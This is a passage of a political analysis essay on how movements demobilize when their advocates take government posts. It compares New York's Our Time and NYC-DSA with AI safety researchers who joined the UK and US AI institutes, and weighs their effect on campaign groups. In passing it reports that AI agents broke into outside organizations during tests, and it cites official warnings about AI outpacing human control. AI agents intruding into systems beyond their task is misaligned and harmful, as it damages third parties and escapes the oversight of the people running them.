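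A levy on salaries can also undermine the independence it is meant to protect, and of all these rules it is the most likely to give a base a stake in its leaders staying in office. Brazil's Workers' Party collects a share of pay from members in elected and appointed posts, so it has more money when its members hold more government jobs. In 2007 Brazil's electoral court barred parties from taking such payments from senior appointees, and a 2017 law allowed them again if the appointee belonged to a party. In the Argentine province of Formosa, the peasant activists who gave their movement 40% of their ministry wages helped keep it going, but the movement then stood to lose that income if it quarrelled with the ministry.

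### Conditions for leaving a government

In principle, a movement could write down in advance what would make it leave a government, to keep its ministers from deciding each time that the compromise at hand isn't worth resigning over.

None of the movements in the earlier cases is known to have left a government by applying a condition it had written beforehand. Pachakutik's ministers were still arguing about whether to leave when Ecuador's president demanded their resignations. The closest example is an established party, Germany's Social Democrats. Many Social Democrats opposed another coalition with Angela Merkel in 2018, and the agreement the party eventually accepted promised a review halfway through the term. In late 2019 the party's members elected two leaders critical of the coalition. The review went ahead, and the party stayed in the coalition until the 2021 election.

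A review clause sets a date for deciding whether to stay in government, but the people deciding will by then have ministries to lose. A stricter condition, such as "we leave if the government extends the reactors' lives", would be harder to evade, but the larger partner would know exactly how far it could go without breaking the agreement. It is also hard to foresee which issue will matter. In 1998 the Greens could have written a very good clause about nuclear power, but it would not have covered Kosovo.

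### Our Time and New York's Democratic Socialists

Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, won New York's mayoral election in November 2025 with the help of about 100,000 volunteers. Two days later, some of his supporters announced a nonprofit called Our Time to keep the volunteers active. Its founders belonged to the New York chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America (NYC-DSA), Mamdani's political organization. According to City & State's *Mamdani-aligned political group Our Time loses almost all staff* (2026), the founders worried that the volunteers would demobilize and that many of them would not want to join an openly socialist group.

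Marshall Ganz, who had trained Obama's volunteers, was advising the Mamdani campaign on how to avoid what he called "the Obama trap". In an interview in The Connector's *Will Mamdani's Movement Avoid "the Obama Trap"?*, he said he had recommended an organization that would have a relationship with the mayor without being his tool. People on the first mass call of Our Time, the group launched by Mamdani's allies, asked in December how it would differ from Obama's Organizing for America. Gothamist's *Zohran Mamdani allies launch group to harness grassroots energy* quotes Our Time's deputy director, Divya Sundaram, who answered that Obama's people "didn't continue the organizing that helped power them to victory". This is a little unfair, since Organizing for America did keep organizing, though it could not put pressure on Democrats.

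Our Time had two safeguards. It was legally separate from both the mayor and the party, much as the Movement 2.0 plan had proposed for Obama's volunteers. It also promised to refuse money from anyone with business before the city and to publish the names of donors who gave more than $1,000, because an earlier mayor's nonprofit had been investigated over its fundraising. But it had no visible way for volunteers to choose or remove its leaders. Micah Sifry raised this at the start of his interview with Ganz for The Connector, and Ganz said he had the same questions.

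The group lasted nine months. It hoped to take 15,000 volunteers to Albany, the state capital, to lobby legislators. In February it helped to organize a rally there for higher taxes on the rich. Mamdani stayed away to avoid complicating his negotiations with the governor, and far fewer people came than the organizers had expected. By April almost all the staff had left, and on 19 August a board member confirmed that the group was closing (Kim 2026, *Grassroots nonprofit that pushed Mamdani’s agenda will close*).

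Another of the group's own board members, Batul Hassan, credited it with victories that included universal childcare and a rent freeze. The rent freeze probably needed little help, since Mamdani had already appointed six members, enough for a majority, to the board that sets the rents.

NYC-DSA had 5,910 members when Mamdani began his campaign in October 2024, 12,860 when he won the general election and 14,360 in March 2026, according to chapter figures reported by City & State. It added about 375 members a month after the election, down from more than 600 a month between the primary and the election. In June 2026 the chapter's candidates swept the city's Democratic primaries. *Volunteers Were the Key to NYC-DSA’s Socialist Sweep* (2026), published in the sympathetic magazine Jacobin, credits thousands of the chapter's volunteers.

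The comparison between NYC-DSA and Our Time is only weak evidence that an organization with members who join and vote will outlast one with a mailing list. NYC-DSA was also much older, the mayor praised it often, and his staff met its leaders regularly. It had an election to fight in June, while Our Time had only issues to campaign on. According to NYC-DSA's co-chair, Grace Mausser, the most active campaign volunteers had joined her group, which left Our Time with those who were hardest to mobilize.

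City Hall was also recruiting organizers. Tascha Van Auken, who ran the campaign's field operation, became head of a new Office of Mass Engagement in January. Kesi Foster, co-director of the advocacy group Partners for Dignity & Rights, followed her. The group's *Co-Executive Director Transition* (2026) announced his move under a headline that included the phrase "the momentum continues". After the election, Van Auken had told supporters that organizers must figure out how to "replicate" themselves as fast as possible, and the campaign had about 700 trained field leaders. NYC-DSA grew after she left, which suggests that it could manage without her.

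In April her office launched Organize NYC, which sent volunteers door to door to encourage residents to testify at the rent hearings. The volunteers were not allowed to suggest what anyone should say, and the city invited landlords as well as tenants. Dissent's *Can Mamdani Build Mass Engagement to Support City Socialism?* suggests that the administration feared lawsuits if it appeared to use public money to influence the decision. It also argues that there is a contradiction in a government office that exists to encourage outside pressure on the government.

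NYC-DSA is freer to take sides, but its closeness to Mayor Mamdani has already caused a dispute. *Should DSA table at Mamdani's government events?* (Sterne, 2026) reports that an ethics watchdog rejected the chapter's claim to be like any other nonprofit at city events. Many people joined the mayor's organization while he was popular, but the membership figures don't show whether it would mobilize them against him or how many would take part.

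## Advocates in AI safety institutes and regulators

Most of the people who entered government to work on the dangers of advanced AI were researchers who had never led volunteers or members. They therefore left behind far less of an organized base than the organizers hired by New York's mayor, who left hundreds of trained field leaders.

Britain announced the first AI safety institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own that month. The British institute grew out of a taskforce led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In April 2023, two months before his appointment, he had written in the Financial Times that governments should slow the race towards what he called "God-like AI". The British and American institutes relied on voluntary agreements with AI companies. The European Commission's AI Office, set up in 2024, is a regulator and has been able to fine AI companies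 since August 2026.

### Who went in and who has left

| Entrant | Earlier role | Government role |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Investor who had called for slower AI development | Chair of the UK institute |
| Jade Leung | Co-founder of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group; then OpenAI | Chief technology officer of the UK institute; prime minister's adviser on AI |
| Geoffrey Irving | Led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind | Research director, then chief scientist, of the UK institute |
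| David Krueger | AI safety academic at Cambridge | Research director at the UK institute |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Head of AI safety at the US institute |
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer scientist who warned publicly of catastrophic risk | Chaired a group drafting the EU's code of practice for AI companies |

None of the people on this list led an organization with a large membership, and they were a minority of the institutes' hires. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a staff of roughly 100, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Pay for most of them is capped at £145,000 a year, and many turned down far larger sums from AI companies. Hogarth sold an early stake in Anthropic that would now be worth far more. SANCO's leaders, by contrast, had raised their incomes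 by entering parliament.

The British institute has lost several of these people. Krueger returned to academic work and later founded Evitable, a nonprofit that tries to organize the public against the AI race. Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a nonprofit for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. In September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung gave up both full-time posts because of personal circumstances. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The institute's directors are now Nate Burnikell and Henry de Zoete, a former adviser to the prime minister who created it.

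The American institute has had more trouble. When it hired Christiano in 2024, some staff at its parent agency reportedly threatened to resign over his links to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human survival. Joan Claybrook had also met resistance from staff she had not chosen. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that in April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The body still had no permanent head in November 2026.

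### New names and new mandates

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new criminal misuse team. Hogarth, quoted by Security Matters, said the institute had focused on security "from the start".

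The change of name to AI Security Institute seems to have altered how ministers described the institute's work more than the work itself. The institute had already tested models for help with weapons and hacking before the change, and afterward it kept researching loss of control, the possibility that AI systems escape human direction. In October 2025 a minister still listed risks from autonomous systems among its subjects (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

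The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept its tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, but it also had to assess foreign rivals' models and resist foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AP found that it had stopped publishing its research and that its staff reported informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, and that a White House official blamed poor coordination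 with the Commerce Department.

### Whether AI safety has a base

PauseAI, founded in 2023, comes closest to having a base in the sense used here. Its volunteers run local groups in several countries, and it wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its protest outside Google DeepMind's London offices in June 2025 drew several dozen people. In February 2026, a march it organized with another group past AI companies' London offices drew a few hundred, according to press accounts. By comparison, the Berlin march against the Iraq war was more than a thousand times as large.

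ControlAI, also founded in 2023, relies more on paid staff. *The invisible side of AI governance* (Charbel-Raphael, 2026) reports that it briefed more than 70 British lawmakers, and later more than 140. By the end of 2025, over 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. ControlAI wants enough support from legislators and enough public pressure to force ministers to act. Its methods are closer to those of the lobbying groups of the 1970s than to those of a residents' association.

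More than 100,000 people signed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. Like Obama's email list, the signature count indicates how many people organizers might approach, but it is a poor guide to how many would come to a meeting.

The open letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026 is harder to classify. Employees can face consequences for signing, so each signature probably means more than one on a public petition. The signers also know things that campaigners don't. But signing a letter once is not continuing activity, and the signers' income comes from companies that a stronger movement would restrain. The letter is therefore good evidence that people in the industry are worried, but weak evidence that the movement has a base.

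The residents who turn up at council meetings in many American towns to oppose data centres do fit the definition. Charbel-Raphael thinks their opposition could wipe out the effect of $200 million of industry political spending. But their complaints are mostly about electricity, water and land, and no institute has recruited its leaders from among them.

AI safety therefore has only a small base that could demobilize, and its closest parallels are Carter's consumer advocates and Australia's femocrats. Its researchers, like Claybrook, brought expertise into agencies whose decisions other people controlled, and some of them, like the femocrats, helped design the offices they worked in. But Australia's Women's Electoral Lobby had dozens of local groups before the femocrats' offices were well established, while the AI institutes and campaign groups began in the same year.

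### Critics who became officials

If the institutes were hiring away the movement's critics, public warnings should become rarer as the institutes add staff, and people who once attacked a policy should begin defending it.

Hogarth comes closest to this. In 2023 he called for a slowdown, and in 2025 he defended the government's decision to drop the word "safety" from the institute's name. He may well have believed what he said, but a chair can hardly criticise his minister's decision in the minister's own announcement, and his reputation as an early critic made his defence more useful to the government. Ralph Nader had made the same complaint about Claybrook.

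The campaign groups have not lost many people to government. None of the best-known leaders of PauseAI or ControlAI is known to have joined an institute, and both groups grew while the institutes were hiring. Most recruits had not been public critics in their previous jobs. Krueger moved in the opposite direction, from the institute to Evitable.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and is critical of the large companies, is a better test of what happens when an advocacy group's leaders join a regulator. In November 2021 the Federal Trade Commission hired AI Now's co-founder Meredith Whittaker and two colleagues, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, as advisers. Kak and West returned the next year to run AI Now, and the group went on criticizing governments. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), it objected to the British institute's new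 partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. Like Nader's groups, AI Now could lose staff but had no mass membership, so its survival is weak evidence of how a volunteer organization would cope.

The institutes could do more harm by attracting people before they become organizers. Charbel-Raphael reports that the training and fellowship programmes ML4Good, Horizon and Talos have placed people in relevant institutions, and encourages readers to consider such jobs. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed, estimated in 2025 that American AI governance employed about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The institutes can't be the main reason for that ratio, because they employ few people and most of the researchers work in think tanks. Funders' preferences probably matter more.

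### What officials can say

British civil servants must carry out ministers' decisions and need permission to speak to the press about their work. If these rules were silencing critics, former campaigners in the civil service would criticize companies freely but rarely criticize their own government.

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving accuses safety teams in AI companies of a narrow outlook and "a dose of groupthink", but says almost nothing critical about ministers. He was also recruiting for the institute and planned to keep advising it, so he had ordinary reasons to be polite.

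Secrecy is easier to document. The British institute publishes research but, according to The New York Times, shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies. In September 2026 Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a meeting it requested in July had not been confirmed until that week. In the United States, Congress asked in August why the center had stopped publishing.

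The strongest evidence that officials can still warn the public came on 30 November 2026. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the institute to release a letter in which its directors had briefed him on the risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors wrote that they had no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They thought it possible, though highly uncertain, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. But *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) was addressed to a prime minister who wanted its warning heard, and it might not have been published if he had found it inconvenient.

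### Access to models

An institute that needs a company's permission to test its models has a reason not to offend the company. This dependence should show up as milder findings about the companies that cooperate most, or as long delays before publication.

The British institute's findings look serious. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and it published its results on Anthropic's Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. But outsiders cannot compare the published findings with the private ones. The companies also limit what the institute can learn by giving its researchers no information about how the leading models were trained.

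In 2026 the American government was the greater threat to access. In a debate recorded by Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off foreigners from Mythos and a second model, Fable. Reports emerged in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was over. The institute disclosed that month that no organization outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Testing of the newest models had resumed by 12 October, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology had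 to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Because Washington can withdraw their access overnight, British officials have reason to be careful about it as well as about the companies. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has made them careful. The companies are also contributing more. TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new British laboratory, separate from the institute, £200 million in credits for using their models, on terms that were still undisclosed in October. The institute's money comes from the government, which promised it another £120 million that month, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

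### The belief that the matter is in hand

A well-known AI safety institute could reassure people who would otherwise campaign. Carter's appointees may have had this effect on the Sierra Club, which grew quickly only after they left office.

Ministers have used the institute in this way. When asked in April 2026 about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to the institute's role in gathering evidence. Lloyd had answered a question about giving it binding powers by describing its research. Some journalists encourage the same impression. An opinion article in Mint, *AI oversight*, presents it as the watchdog that American technology leaders say they want, although it cannot make a company do anything.

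There is no direct evidence that the institute has reassured the public. AI safety was never a mass cause, so few people could have stopped campaigning because of it. Burnham told a parliamentary committee in November that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen as an issue since he took office in July. The issue rose while the institute was better funded and better known than ever, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside organizations during tests. If the institute has been calming people, those incidents outweighed the effect.

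Its work may even have helped the case for stronger rules. In October Narayan promised to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover loss-of-control risks, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. After the directors' letter, Burnham called for an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

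### Insiders and outsiders

Charbel-Raphael, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), makes the fullest case for working out of public view inside government. He began as what he calls a "bazooka", someone who delivers an urgent message regardless of what the official needs. He now recommends being a "useful assistant", who helps with the official's current problem, earns trust and is later consulted on larger ones. He reasons that a campaigner with hundreds of legislators to approach can risk annoying a few, but that in a French ministry perhaps three or four people matter, they all know one another, and one bad first meeting can end access to all of them.

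About 70% of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. For example, a UNESCO working group was drafting a report on "red lines" for AI that covered forbidden uses of AI but not forbidden behaviour by AI systems themselves. CeSIA wrote a section on forbidden behaviour, and the group included it.

Charbel-Raphael acknowledges that the insider approach has weaknesses. Advocates can lose access to a minister's advisers after an election, and they stay within what officials already find acceptable. He measures success partly by how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that such citations mostly go to ideas that were already widely accepted. A colleague suggested to Charbel-Raphael that insiders gained access because of outside pressure, and he partly agrees.

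A reader named Tom, who works on AI policy in France, made a sharper objection in the comments on Charbel-Raphael's LessWrong post. He argued that outsiders can't criticize work they can't see, so poor work goes uncorrected, and one clumsy group can ruin a channel for everyone without anybody noticing. He also thought that trusted advisers have a strong incentive to avoid unwelcome subjects and may end up slowing things down. He wanted insiders to explain their reasoning openly. He seems right about the risk, though officials will confide less in an adviser who publishes every memo.

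In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving explained that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that few senior researchers worked close to policy. Two years later he was more convinced of the case for working in government. He recalls helping, in his first days, to word commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul, and he says that friction inside government has eased because good results earn the institute more freedom. He adds that much of its influence happens behind the scenes, which readers have to take on trust. He had also come to think that he underrated independent research when he left DeepMind.

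The argument that public pressure is missing rests largely on how quickly governments lost interest in AI safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, contrasts Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with the Paris summit of early 2025, where the American vice-president said he was "not here to talk about AI safety". Experts worked inside the British and American institutes throughout that period but could not prevent the change. She suggests building public concern, finding policies that also serve other government aims, and preparing proposals for the next time politicians are interested.

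Voters might have made the retreat politically riskier. The evidence is still mixed, because the British institute kept its research and gained money after its renaming, while the American one lost its directors and stopped publishing. Both had capable insiders, so differences between the two governments probably explain these outcomes better than anything the advocates did. That is a reason to want support that does not depend on who is in office. Charbel-Raphael has argued elsewhere that political will, more than research, is now the bottleneck.

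Both the directors, who had the prime minister's attention, and a newly worried public influenced him in November 2026. The institute gave him his only trusted account of the danger, but he might not have published it if the public hadn't been worried. It isn't possible to tell from this episode which influence mattered more.

### Signs that the pattern is occurring

So far there is little sign of demobilization, partly because nobody publishes attendance figures for the campaign groups over several years. PauseAI and similar groups could start recording turnout and active volunteers now, while there are few enough people to count by hand. If these numbers fell lastingly in Britain after the government gave its institute new powers, but not in countries with weak institutes, that would suggest supporters think the problem is being dealt with. A fall everywhere would point to another cause,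 such as a year without incidents.

Departures would matter more if they came from groups with volunteers. If a government hired PauseAI's national organizers, and the local groups that lost them stopped meeting while others kept meeting, the case would begin to resemble SANCO's.

Changes in what people say are easier to follow. Campaigners who depend on friends in an institute might stop naming ministers in their statements, or drop a demand for binding law once the government offers voluntary standards. The lawmakers who backed ControlAI's call are easy to watch because their later questions and votes are public. It would be a bad sign if many of them began citing the institute in their replies to constituents' letters.

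A movement base that never forms would be harder to detect than one that shrinks. Researchers could look for signs of this by asking graduates of AI safety training programmes each year where they went to work and, if they chose government, whether they had considered organizing instead.

A government may close an institute or forbid it to publish warnings. CAISI has already gone quiet, and so far mainly members of Congress, policy experts and OpenAI have protested. If the British institute also went quiet, the number of people who protested outside Parliament that month would be the best measure of whether AI safety had built a base.
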